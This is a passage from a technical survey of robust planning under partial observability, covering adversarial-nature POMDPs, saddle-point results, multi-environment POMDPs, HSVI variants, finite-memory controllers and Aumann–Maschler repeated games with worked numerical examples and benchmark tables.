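The order of play can matter far more than stickiness. In another counterexample from Bovy and colleagues, the state is visible and the agent makes one decision. Action $a$ gives a reward of 300 with probability $p$, and action $b$ gives 300 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature moves first, the agent can choose between the actions with a fair coin and get an expected reward of 150 whatever $p$ is. If nature moves second, it sets $p=0.1$ after $a$ and $p=0.9$ after $b$, so every policy has an expected reward of 30.

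The set is not sa-rectangular, because both actions share one unknown probability. If each action had its own, nature could set both to their most harmful values in advance and would gain nothing by waiting.

Order of play can still matter when the unknowns for different actions are independent, if the same unknown affects more than one state. Bovy and colleagues give an example with static uncertainty in which $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Action $a$ gives a reward of 300 with probability $p$. Suppose nature sets the game's other unknown to its most harmful value. Action $b$ then gives an average immediate reward of 10 and leads half the time to another decision, where $a$ gives a reward of 100 with probability $1-p$. The expected reward from playing $b$ and then $a$ is therefore $10+50(1-p)$.

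If nature sees the opening action, it sets $p=0.1$ after $a$, which leaves 30, and $p=0.4$ after $b$, which leaves 40. The agent opens with $b$ and gets 40. If nature must choose before it sees the opening action, the agent can open with $a$ one time in seven. It then earns

$$\tfrac17\cdot 300p+\tfrac67\,(60-50p)=51\tfrac37$$

for every $p$.

### Saddle points with and without a last step

For ordinary Markov games, the theory guarantees a value that is the same whichever player announces its policy first. Bovy and colleagues prove a similar result for every robust POMDP with a fixed number of steps. If $V^{\pi,\sigma}$ is the return when the agent uses π and nature uses σ, then

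$$\sup_\pi\inf_\sigma V^{\pi,\sigma}=\inf_\sigma\sup_\pi V^{\pi,\sigma}.$$

Both policies may depend on history and randomise. This equality is called a saddle-point condition. The theorem is consistent with the values of 30 and 150 because announcing a policy in advance is different from moving first within a round. Each order of play defines a separate game with its own saddle point.

Standard theorems don't cover these games, because nature can choose from infinitely many probabilities. The agent, however, has finitely many observations and actions, so it has only finitely many deterministic policies over a fixed number of steps. Bovy and colleagues let each player randomise over complete deterministic policies, which makes the return linear in each player's mixing probabilities. They then apply a 1986 theorem by Lopez and Vercher on games of this kind. The result also covers visible states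 with non-rectangular sets, a case they say nobody had proved in general.

In 2024, Bovy and colleagues left open whether the saddle-point condition holds for discounted games that never end, and whether these games have an equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies that neither player can improve on. The condition can be derived from their theorem. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the game is stopped after $K$ steps. This changes the return of any pair of policies by at most $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem applies to the shortened game if the state includes the time and the rewards include the discount. In the endless game, the two sides of the equation can therefore differ by at most $2\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$. This bound goes to zero as $K$ grows, so the two sides are equal. This does not prove that nature has a policy that attains the common value, so it does not establish an equilibrium.

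Neither argument provides a practical algorithm. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 100 steps makes the bound about 0.0005. But with two observations and two actions, the agent has about $10^{60}$ possible histories of that length. The agent could summarise them in a belief only if it knew nature's policy. Bovy and colleagues' proof uses an auxiliary game whose state includes nature's policy so far. That state can help a planner who reasons about both players, but the agent can't work it out from its observations during play.

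### Which adversary earlier algorithms assume

Bovy and colleagues classify six planning algorithms for robust POMDPs that predate these distinctions. The methods of Osogami (2015), Chamie and Mostafa (2018), Saghafian (2018) and Nakao and colleagues (2021) assume dynamic uncertainty and let nature see the action. Those of Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) assume static uncertainty and make nature move first. None of the six uses partial stickiness or the other two combinations. Differences between the values reported for the two sets of methods can therefore come from the assumed adversary as well as from the algorithm.

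Nakao and colleagues also let the agent observe nature's earlier choices. The agent can then apply Bayes' rule using the probabilities nature chose, so its belief no longer depends on a guess about nature's policy. This removes a major obstacle to value iteration over beliefs, but a drone would rarely get this information about the wind.

In the problem Saghafian poses, the model is fixed but unknown, so the uncertainty is static and nature moves first. The solution method, however, lets nature choose again at every step after seeing the action.

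For a planner who wants a worst-case guarantee, this mismatch is safe but can be costly, just as the robust update is on a non-rectangular set. In the game with the light, the policy designed for dynamic uncertainty guarantees $65\tfrac12$ in the static game too, only $1\tfrac16$ less than the best policy. The loss is larger in the game with one decision. If nature moves second, every policy guarantees 30, so a solver may return the policy that always plays $a$. That policy still guarantees only 30 when nature must move first, although a coin toss would guarantee 150. (Saghafian's nature is not purely adversarial, so these figures don't measure losses in his own examples.)

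The opposite mismatch is unsafe because the computed guarantee can be too high. In the game with the light, a designer who assumed static uncertainty would expect at least $66\tfrac23$, but the agent could earn as little as $62\tfrac23$ if $q$ changed with the colour.

### Logical objectives and the limits of computation

Some tasks have no natural reward per step. For example, a drone may have to stay out of a no-fly zone forever or eventually reach its destination. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) study such logical objectives in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. They assume dynamic uncertainty, let nature see the action, and require an sa-rectangular uncertainty set. For each state and action, the permitted distributions must also be the mixtures of a finite list of distributions.

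Under these assumptions, they prove that robust POMDPs and partially observable Markov games are equivalent. Turning a robust POMDP into a game is straightforward. After every state and action, nature gets a separate move in which it picks a distribution from the finite list. It can produce any permitted mixture by randomising its choice.

The reverse direction is harder because the timing differs. In the game, nature may receive a new observation between the agent's action and nature's own move. In a robust POMDP, nature must respond to the agent's action immediately. Latha and colleagues therefore insert an extra state before each of nature's moves, where the agent has only one useful action and nature receives its new observation on arrival. Nature's move then becomes a choice from the uncertainty set at that state. Both translations take linear time, so complexity results for one model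 carry over to the other.

The results use two terms for how hard a yes-or-no question is. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in a finite time. A question is EXPTIME-complete if an algorithm can answer it within $2^{q(n)}$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the input and $q$ is some polynomial, and if it is at least as hard as every other question with such an algorithm. An EXPTIME-complete question provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-hardness rules one out only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

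The table gives the answers when nature sees the full state and only the agent is uninformed.

| Objective | Can one policy succeed with probability 1? | Can policies get as close to probability 1 as desired? | Can the agent guarantee a given probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state (safety) | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Reach a target | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
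| Visit a target infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Enter a bad state only finitely often | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

If nature also has only partial information, two questions in the table become open problems: whether one policy can reach a target with probability 1, and whether one policy can visit it infinitely often with probability 1. The other entries stay the same. If both sides see the full state, every question in the table is decidable.

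For safety, probability 1 can be easier to handle than, say, 95%, because an agent that must avoid a bad state with certainty needs to know only which states are possible. It can keep a list of every state it might be in under any permitted choice by nature, and pick actions that are safe for the whole list. Unlike a belief, the list doesn't depend on nature's policy, and there are only finitely many possible lists. A drone with 20 possible positions has $2^{20}-1$ nonempty lists, or just over a million, and each further position roughly doubles that number, which explains the exponential time. At 95%, the agent may have to accept some risk, and then the exact probabilities matter.

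Some of the difficulty exists even without an adversary. An ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP with one permitted model, and Kraske and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy for it is already undecidable in the worst case. The undecidable questions in the table also involve unlimited time with no discounting, so a distant event counts as much as one at the next step. With discounting, an algorithm can leave out the distant future and still compute the value to any chosen accuracy under these assumptions, although the number of histories may make this impractical.

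## An adversary that picks one model from a finite list

A robust POMDP is easier to handle when nature must choose from a few complete models before play begins. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of an endangered bird whose population is low, middling or high, but observers can report only "low" or "high". At each step, a manager either controls the feral cats that hunt the birds or does nothing. Two experts think that controlling the cats lifts a low population 40% of the time, and a third thinks it does so 80% of the time. The first two also disagree about how often a middling population looks low, with one estimating 50% of the time and the other 40%. The manager wants one policy that does as well as possible whichever expert is right.

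A multi-environment POMDP is a list of $n$ POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. Everything else may differ from model to model, including the rewards and the starting probabilities. If $V_i^\pi$ is the return of policy π in model $i$, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{i}\;V_i^\pi.$$

Nature moves first, picking one model from a finite list, and the uncertainty is static. Such a list is generally neither convex nor rectangular, so iterating the robust Bellman operator would converge to the value of a different game. The two-environment game is the smallest case, with $n=2$.

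### A hidden index in place of an unknown strategy

We can add the index $i$ to the state, making it $(s,i)$. The index never changes, and the agent never sees it. The adversary controls only the probability $b(i)$ that play starts in each model. Bovy and colleagues call a POMDP an adversarial-belief POMDP when an adversary picks its initial belief from a set. They prove that it is a one-sided game in which the adversary's first move fixes the starting state and its later moves have no effect. The game needs an extra opening step for that first move, so they divide the later rewards by γ to cancel the added discount.

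If the adversary randomises over the list, a single model still holds throughout rather than a blend of them, so the agent can learn which one it is.

Earlier, the agent could not update its belief because Bayes' rule requires the adversary's strategy, which the agent did not know. Here that strategy consists only of the starting probabilities $b$, so ordinary Bayesian updating works once $b$ is given. The agent doesn't know $b$ either, but a planner can avoid needing it by computing each plan's value in every model separately.

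Bovy and colleagues also show how to change the way the models in a list differ without changing the problem. They can rewrite any list so that its models differ only in their transitions, with a moderate increase in size. They can then convert the result so that the models share their transitions and differ only in observations and rewards. This second step runs all the models side by side, so five models with 10 states each become models with 100,000 states.

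### Plans as vectors

An α-vector lists the value of one fixed plan from every hidden state. If the agent's belief is $b$, the plan is worth $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$. A planner can build long plans from short ones. The new plan starts with some action $a$ and then, for each observation $z$ that might follow, continues with an existing plan whose vector is $\alpha_z$:

$$\alpha(s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',z}T(s'|s,a)\,O(z|s',a)\,\alpha_z(s').$$

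Here $T$ and $O$ are the probabilities of the next state and the next observation. If Γ is the set of vectors found so far, the best value at belief $b$ is

$$V(b)=\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s).$$

This is value iteration over beliefs, in a form a computer can store. It converges by the usual contraction argument, but the set of plans can grow very fast. With two actions and two observations, successive rounds produce 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than two billion plans. Solvers keep the number down by discarding any vector that another matches or beats in every state.

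In the two-environment game, the agent can open with L and then keep to whichever action is rewarded. This plan has value 10 if ψ = 1 and 9 if ψ = 2, which we write as the vector (10, 9). Opening with R instead gives (9, 10). Always playing L gives (10, 0), which a solver would discard because it is never better than (10, 9). If $b$ is the probability that ψ = 1, the best value is the larger of $9+b$ and $10-b$. The adversary minimizes this by choosing $b=\tfrac12$, giving a value of 9.5.

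An ordinary POMDP solver, given that belief, would return one of the two plans, since each is worth 9.5 there. But either plan by itself guarantees only 9. To guarantee 9.5 the agent has to mix them, and a linear programme finds the right mixture. (A linear programme maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves very large ones.) It chooses a probability $y(\alpha)$ for each plan so as to

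$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\alpha}y(\alpha)\,\alpha(s)\ge v\ \text{ for every starting state } s \text{ open to the adversary.}$$

For the two plans, with probability $y$ on the first, the constraints are $10y+9(1-y)\ge v$ and $9y+10(1-y)\ge v$. The best choice is $y=\tfrac12$, which gives $v=9.5$. The best weights are not always equal. If opening with L under $\psi=2$ lowered the return by 3 instead of 1, the vectors would be $(10, 7)$ and $(9, 10)$, and the best choice would be $y=\tfrac14$, which guarantees $9.25$.

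A companion linear programme finds the starting belief $b$ that is worst for the agent. Both programmes have the same optimal value, so the mixture's worst-case value equals the best value any policy can achieve under that belief. The agent can draw a plan from the mixture at the start and follow it to the end. Alternatively, a theorem of Harold Kuhn's converts the mixture into a policy that randomises at each step. After any history, the agent considers only the plans that would have produced its past actions, and picks each next action with probability proportional to the total weight of the plans that prescribe it. In the two-environment game, this means tossing a coin once, at the first step.

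### Searching from the worst starting belief

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) is an established method for POMDPs that avoids listing every plan. It keeps a lower bound on $V$, made of α-vectors, and an upper bound, made of values at selected beliefs. Each search starts from the initial belief and updates both bounds as it goes. At each step, it takes the action that is best under the upper bound and follows the observation that leads to the widest gap between the bounds. Errors at depth $t$ are discounted by $\gamma^t$, so the search can stop there once the gap is at most $\epsilon/\gamma^t$.

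Ordinary HSVI closes the gap only at the initial belief it was given, and here the adversary picks that belief. Bovy and colleagues' algorithm, AB-HSVI, therefore uses the linear programme to find the worst starting belief $b^*$ under the current lower bound, runs one search from $b^*$, and repeats. It stops when the gap at the worst belief is below ε. The mixture of plans then guarantees some value $v$, and no policy, even one with unlimited memory, can guarantee more than $V(b^*)$, which is less than $v+\epsilon$. The mixture's guarantee is therefore within ε of the best possible.

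No benchmarks existed for this problem, so Bovy and colleagues adapted two. In RockSample, a robot crosses a grid with rocks at known positions. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. It can also check a rock remotely, with a reliability that depends on the distance. The adversary decides which rocks are good, and each combination of good and bad rocks is one model. The table shows results for randomly placed rocks, with γ = 0.95 and a one-hour time limit.

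| Grid and rocks | Models | Value if the model is known | Robust guarantee | Worst value if the robot assumes the wrong model | Seconds to solve the models separately | Seconds for AB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, 1 good of 2 | 2 | 16.31 to 17.65 | 15.55 | −1.35 | 20 | 42 |
| 3 × 3, 1 good of 3 | 3 | 15.88 to 17.60 | 14.17 | −0.88 | 44 | 775 |
| 3 × 3, 1 good of 4 | 4 | 17.17 to 18.07 | 14.37 | −1.35 | 44 | 2,841 |
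| 3 × 3, 2 good of 3 | 3 | 23.75 to 26.22 | 22.56 | 5.70 | 164 | 891 |
| 6 × 6, 1 good of 2 | 2 | 14.78 to 16.01 | 14.09 | −2.04 | 403 | 1,008 |

No policy can guarantee more than the lowest value obtained when the model is known. The robust policy comes within 0.7 to 2.8 of that bound, so not knowing the model reduces the guaranteed value only slightly here. Computing the policy takes a lot of time, though, and the number of models affects that time more than the size of the grid does. With five models on the 3 × 3 grid, AB-HSVI had guaranteed only 10.94 after an hour, and a gap of 5.16 remained. Running time also depends on the layout. On a 4 × 4 grid with two rocks, the algorithm took 131 seconds when the rocks were next to the start and 1,589 seconds when they were in distant corners.

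Comparing the robust policy with one planned for a wrongly assumed model overstates the robust policy's advantage, because a robot that plans as if it knew which rocks are good gains nothing by checking them. A stronger baseline would give every model equal odds and solve a single ordinary POMDP. In the two-environment game, planning for ψ = 1 alone makes the agent play L forever, which guarantees 0. Planning for equal odds produces one of the two adaptive plans, which guarantees 9, and the linear programme raises the guarantee to 9.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from allowing for both models. Bovy and colleagues do not report an equal-odds baseline for RockSample, so it is unknown how much of the gain there comes from worst-case planning.

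Their other benchmark generates random versions of the bird problem. With three population levels, three actions and three experts, AB-HSVI took 59 seconds when the experts disagreed only about transitions, 85 seconds when they disagreed only about observations, and 2,039 seconds when they disagreed about both. With four or five levels, none of these versions converged within the hour. Across the seven problem sizes, AB-HSVI solved five versions where the experts disagreed only about observations, two where they disagreed only about transitions, and one where they disagreed about both.

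A designer can write RockSample as a single larger model with an adversarial starting state instead of a list of models. The paper's main text says the single model is faster on all but two instances, but in the appendix's timings the list is faster on five of seven. The appendix suggests this is because the solver can skip all of a model's states with one check once the robot has ruled that model out.

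### An adversary that acts at every step

An adversary that keeps acting can change the hidden state after the agent has learned something about it. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) extends HSVI to this case. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) adds the full proofs and a way to play the resulting strategies. The adversary in these games sees the state and everything the agent has seen and done, but not the action the agent is about to take.

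Suppose the agent's belief is $b$. It chooses a distribution π over its actions, and the adversary chooses a rule $\sigma(d|s)$ that gives the probability of its own action $d$ in each hidden state. The Bellman operator is

$$(HV)(b)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}\Big[\mathbb E_{b,\pi,\sigma}[r]+\gamma\sum_{a,o}\Pr(a,o)\,V\big(b^{a,o}_\sigma\big)\Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}_\sigma$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action $a$ and observation $o$ if the adversary follows σ.

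This operator is a contraction by the usual argument, because for fixed π and σ it evaluates any two guesses for $V$ at the same next beliefs with the same probabilities. The argument did not apply to the update on observations, because its probabilities changed with the value estimates. Here $V$ takes the belief as input, so the formula accounts for how σ affects what the agent learns. Horák and colleagues prove that repeating the update converges to the value of the game.

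The argument works only if the adversary is fully informed. In a general game, each player must reason about what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on without end. A fully informed adversary can reconstruct the agent's belief from the agent's actions and observations, and the agent does not need to reason about what the adversary believes. The agent's guarantee still holds if the real opponent knows less.

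The result applies to the drifting parameters of the TC-RMDP when the agent cannot see ψ. With finitely many states, actions and parameter values, this problem is a one-sided game in which the hidden state is ψ and the adversary's action is the next increment. Value iteration over beliefs is guaranteed to converge in this game, unlike value iteration on the visible state.

### Using a belief that depends on the adversary's strategy

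The update for $b^{a,o}_\sigma$ still depends on the adversary's strategy σ, which the agent never observes. But solving the game produces equilibrium strategies for both players, so the agent can use the adversary's equilibrium strategy as σ in Bayes' rule.

A variant of the two-environment game shows how the resulting belief can be used. The agent knows ψ at the start. Before each action the adversary may secretly switch ψ, but every switch gives the agent a bonus of 0.2. The agent learns the current ψ from its reward. If it plays the action that suits the last known ψ with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ when the adversary leaves ψ alone and $1-p+0.2$ when the adversary switches it. With $p=0.6$ both are 0.6, and the adversary's equilibrium strategy is to switch half the time. The update $v\leftarrow 0.6+0.9\,v$ converges to 6.

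In equilibrium, the agent therefore believes that both values of ψ are equally likely at the next step. This belief is correct as long as the adversary plays its equilibrium strategy. If it doesn't, the belief is wrong, but the agent still earns 0.6 per step because its mixture of actions earns that much whatever the adversary does.

The belief alone would not be enough to choose an action. At even odds both actions are worth 0.6, so an agent that only maximised expected reward under its belief might always play the action that suited the last ψ. An adversary that switched ψ every time would then limit the agent to the bonus, for a total of 2 instead of 6.

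In longer games the agent can protect itself by keeping an α-vector alongside its belief. The adversary sees the hidden state, so it can respond to a plan differently in each state, and each entry of the vector gives the worst case for one state. After each action and observation, the agent moves to the continuation its plan specifies for that pair. Its guarantee then depends on the vector, not the belief. Horák and colleagues give an online procedure that turns approximate values into actions, and prove that it secures at least the equilibrium value minus ε.

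Working with beliefs takes a lot of computation. There are infinitely many of them, and because the agent must randomise, even one update at a single belief requires solving a linear programme. Rounding beliefs to a grid would make the table finite, but it can again remove the convergence guarantee. Horák and colleagues note that RTDP-Bel, a POMDP method that stores values this way, may oscillate without converging, although it often works well in practice. Their algorithm instead keeps upper and lower bounds, as HSVI does. They tested it on games of pursuit, patrol and search, the largest with 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. A robot with 100 visible states and 50 possible masses would have 5,000 states, more than the largest game they tested.

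### When neither side sees everything

Nature may also have only partial information. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) covers this general case for games with a fixed number of steps. A belief about the state is no longer enough to choose an action, because each player's best action also depends on what the opponent may have seen and how the opponent would react to it.

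An occupancy state replaces the belief. It gives the probability of every possible pair of histories, one for each player. The current occupancy state and both players' rules for the current step determine the next occupancy state, and the value of the game satisfies a Bellman equation. But neither player can observe the occupancy state during play, so only the planner can use it.

Delage and colleagues use matching pennies to illustrate the main difficulty. One player secretly chooses heads or tails, and the other then tries to choose the opposite side. If the first player tosses a fair coin, every reply is equally good, including "always heads". But "always heads" is not a safe strategy for the whole game, because the first player could exploit it by always choosing heads. A planner that solves the later part of a game separately may therefore find a strategy that is optimal there but unsafe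 overall, as in the game with the bonus. Delage and colleagues derive bounds on the value that come with safe strategies, and they prove that their version of HSVI reaches an ε-optimal solution in finite time.

An occupancy state can be very large. With two actions and two observations for each player, there are $16^5$, or just over a million, pairs of histories after five steps. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský study an easier, intermediate case in which both players are uninformed but each can reconstruct the other's beliefs about the state. Their algorithm closely approximates the value of games with hundreds of states.

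### Controllers with limited memory

Long lists of models call for a different compromise, which is to limit the agent to a finite-state controller. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) does this for essentially the same problem that Bovy, Probine and colleagues study, which it calls a hidden-model POMDP. In one example, a robot has to cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle that may be in any of three places. The robot can sense only whether the obstacle is in its current row. A controller designed for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in some other position. A robust controller with two memory nodes crosses safely in at least 98% of attempts wherever the obstacle is.

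The controller plays action $a$ with probability $\delta(a|n,z)$, where $n$ is its current memory node and $z$ the current observation, and moves to node $n'$ with probability $\eta(n'|n,z)$. Its value in a given model satisfies

$$V(s,n)=\sum_a\delta(a|n,z)\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s',n'}T(s'|s,a)\,\eta(n'|n,z)\,V(s',n')\Big].$$

The equations have no discount factor because every run ends at a goal. They are linear and contain no beliefs, so a computer can evaluate a fixed controller exactly, even though finding the best policy is undecidable in general.

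The method, called RFPG, alternates between finding the model in which the current controller does worst and taking ten gradient steps to improve the controller in that model.

Checking 100,000 models one at a time would be too slow, so the search for the worst one uses formal verification, which derives provable bounds from a description of the system. For each state and action, Galesloot and colleagues group the models that agree on the reward and the next-state probabilities. A verifier can then compute the controller's value against a rectangular adversary, which can pick a new group at every step. That value is a lower bound on the controller's value in every model on the list. If the bound for some part of the list is above the value in a model already checked, the worst model cannot be in that part, and the verifier can skip it. The rectangular adversary's extra power does not make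 the final result too pessimistic, because it is used only to speed up the search for the worst single model on the list.

The verified worst case is a guarantee for every model on the list, but the optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best controller. A gradient step that helps in one model can hurt in another. Suppose a controller without memory plays the two-environment game and chooses L with probability 0.52. It does worst under ψ = 2, where it earns 4.8. A step that lowers the probability by 0.15 helps there but reduces the return under ψ = 1 to 3.7, which is the new worst case. Smaller steps reduce this effect, and RFPG returns the best controller it has verified, but that controller may be only locally good.

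The form of the controller can also exclude the best policy. The controller draws its action and its next memory node separately, so it cannot store the result of a random choice of action. If it observes only wins and losses in the two-environment game, it can reach 9 with a fixed opening action but cannot reach the full 9.5. Adding the last action to the observation would solve this.

Galesloot and colleagues tested RFPG on six benchmarks, giving each run one hour. The baselines could not handle the full lists of models, so they trained on random subsets of ten. Some baselines solved each of the ten models separately and kept the controller with the best worst case. Others treated the ten models as equally likely, a comparison missing from the RockSample tests. The table shows the worst-case value of the resulting controllers on the full list, where 1 is the value for RFPG trained on all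 the models. Higher values are better.

| Benchmark | Models | States per model | Best baseline, trained on ten models | RFPG, trained on ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 299 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | about 4,000 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | about 13,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | about 12,000 | 380 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
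| DPM (power management) | about 131,000 | 737 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

On the three longest lists, training on all the models clearly helped. On the shorter lists, giving ten models equal odds worked about as well as RFPG, and on Avoid the RFPG controller trained on ten models beat the one that had all 1,600 available. Galesloot and colleagues don't explain this result. Larger models make each gradient step slower, so the full run may have needed more than an hour.

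When all methods were judged only on the ten models they had trained on, RFPG beat every baseline on four of the six benchmarks. In another test, a randomly chosen model replaced the worst one at each round. This made little difference on Network, with 140 models, but made values much lower and more erratic on DPM.

No one has compared AB-HSVI and RFPG directly, and they suit different problems. AB-HSVI comes within a known distance of the best possible guarantee, but an hour was not enough for it to do this on a 3 × 3 grid with five or six models. RFPG handles more than 100,000 models, enough to cover three physical parameters with fifty settings each, but it does not measure how much better another controller might do. Galesloot and colleagues note that a finite list can approximate a continuous uncertainty set as closely as desired, although the verified value then covers only the settings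 on the list.

### Controllers extracted from neural networks

RFPG computes its gradients over the whole state space, which is slow when the models are large. A recurrent neural network can learn from simulated runs instead, but its memory can take infinitely many values, so nobody can compute its worst-case return exactly. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called Lexpop.

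Lexpop trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning and then builds a finite-state controller that imitates it. It does this either by merging histories after which the network behaves in statistically similar ways, or by training a second network whose memory has a chosen number of discrete nodes. A verifier finds the model on which the controller performs worst, and Lexpop adds that model to the collection on which it continues to train the original network. Keeping earlier models in the collection makes training less likely to reopen an old weakness while fixing a new one.

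Pessimistic iterative planning (Galesloot et al., ECAI 2025) applies a similar loop to robust POMDPs, whose uncertainty sets may contain infinitely many models. Like Lexpop, it trains a recurrent network on worst-case models and extracts a controller. According to Hudák and colleagues, it uses approximate solutions of those models to train the network, whereas Lexpop uses reinforcement learning, and relying on these solutions limits both the size of the problems it can handle and the quality of its results.

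The table compares RFPG with Lexpop's discrete-memory extraction, again with one hour per run. Each figure is the verified worst-case value averaged over the middle half of ten runs, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Models | States per model | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | 12,000 | 380 | −205.1 | −218.3 |
| Network | 140 | about 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
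| Avoid | 1,600 | about 13,000 | −174.2 | −163.2 |
| Drone | 3,200 | about 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, large | 7,056 | about 45,000 | −228.4 | −170.5 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | about 262,000 | −2,113.8 | −86.9 |

RFPG did better on the small models and Lexpop on the large ones. The differences were widest on Drone and Moving obstacles, partly because RFPG ran there with a single memory node, which limits it to a stationary policy. Hudák and colleagues reduced its memory because it could not finish one round with the usual amount. They left out DPM, the benchmark with the longest list of models, because its observations have no features for a network to use.

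As with RFPG, the guarantee covers the extracted controller's return in every listed model, but not how close that controller is to the best one. Extraction can also lower the return. On the large version of Avoid, the network kept improving during training while the controllers extracted from it fell further behind. When Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network use continuous memory, it matched the original network, so the loss came from restricting the memory to a few discrete nodes.

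## Long games whose average value has no limit

Nearly all the convergence guarantees so far depend on discounting, and the contraction argument fails at γ = 1. But a robot that runs for months has no natural discount factor, and its designer may care about the average reward per step. An analysis with a fixed γ also doesn't show whether the game's average value converges as the game gets longer, which matters for such a robot.

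Rewards lie between 0 and 1 throughout. To compare games of different lengths, we multiply discounted returns by $\lambda=1-\gamma$, which gives a weighted average of the rewards in which roughly the first $1/\lambda$ steps count most. Let $v_\lambda$ be the value of the discounted game on this scale, and $v_n$ the value when the agent's payoff is its average reward over $n$ steps. The game has a limit value if $v_\lambda$ and $v_n$ converge to the same number as $\lambda$ goes to 0 and $n$ goes to infinity.

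### An adversary that knows the payoffs

In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated games in which only one player knows the payoffs. Chance picks one of two payoff matrices, the first with probability $p$, and tells only the adversary which it is. That matrix then applies at every step. Both players see each other's actions, but the agent does not see its payoffs. Suppose the matrices are

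$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the agent chooses the row and the adversary the column.

If the adversary ignored what it knows, the agent would face the averaged game $pG_1+(1-p)G_2$ at each step. It would play the top row with probability $1-p$ and get an expected payoff of $p(1-p)$ against either column. But the informed adversary can always play right under $G_1$ and left under $G_2$, so the agent gets 0 at every step. The adversary's first move reveals the matrix, but the agent can't benefit because both rows give 0 in the column the adversary keeps playing.

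Swapping the ones and zeros reverses the conclusion. The averaged game is now worth $1-p(1-p)$, or ¾ at $p=\tfrac12$. In a long game the adversary does best to ignore its information, so the agent gets this value. If the adversary instead played left under the first matrix and right under the second, the agent would soon recognise the matrix and switch to the row that always pays 1.

Aumann and Maschler found a formula that covers both cases. If $u(p)$ is the value of the averaged game, the long-run value is the largest convex function that never exceeds $u$. For $u(p)=p(1-p)$, which is 0 at both ends and positive in between, the long-run value is 0 for every $p$. The function $u(p)=1-p(1-p)$ is already convex, so the long-run value is $u$ itself. Most of the literature lets the informed player maximise, so there the formula is the smallest concave function that never falls below $u$.

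The formula also covers an adversary that reveals part of what it knows. Suppose $u$ is 1 at $p=\tfrac12$ but 0 at $p=\tfrac14$ and $p=\tfrac34$. Starting from $p=\tfrac12$, the adversary can open with left with probability $\tfrac34$ under the first matrix and $\tfrac14$ under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first matrix is then $\tfrac34$ after left and $\tfrac14$ after right. From then on the adversary ignores its information and holds the agent to 0, and the opening move has almost no effect on a long average. More generally, the adversary can reach any weighted average of values of $u$ at beliefs that average to $p$ under the same weights. The lowest of these is the convex function's value at $p$.

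### A target for each matrix

The agent's belief again depends on the adversary's unknown strategy, but the agent sees both actions, so it can calculate the reward each step would have given under each matrix. It keeps a running average of these rewards for each matrix and tries to raise both averages to a target.

The targets come from a straight line that touches the convex function at $p$ and never rises above it. The target $t_1$ is the line's height at probability 1, and $t_2$ is its height at probability 0. An agent that meets both targets earns $pt_1+(1-p)t_2$ on average, which is the long-run value. In the swapped game with $p=\tfrac12$, both targets are ¾.

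David Blackwell's theory of approachability, from 1956, shows how to meet them. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which the two running averages fall short, counting a target already met as 0. If either is positive, the agent sets $q=d_1/(d_1+d_2)$ and plays an optimal mixture for the averaged game at $q$. Whatever the adversary does, the expected payoffs $g_1$ and $g_2$ under the two matrices then satisfy

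$$q\,g_1+(1-q)\,g_2\;\ge\;u(q)\;\ge\;q\,t_1+(1-q)\,t_2.$$

The next payoffs therefore tend to reduce the shortfall, or at least not increase it, apart from random variation that averages out. The expected squared distance from the targets is at most $2/n$ after $n$ steps, so after 10,000 steps the shortfall is typically no more than about 0.014. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) uses approachability to prove the guarantee even when the agent receives only signals about the adversary's actions.

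In the swapped game, the agent plays the top row with probability $1-q$. This row can lose only under the first matrix, so the agent plays it less when the average for that matrix falls behind. If a stationary agent plays the top row with probability $x$, the adversary can hold it to $1-x$ under the first matrix and $x$ under the second. At $p=\tfrac12$, the stationary agent therefore guarantees only ½, while the agent with memory guarantees ¾.

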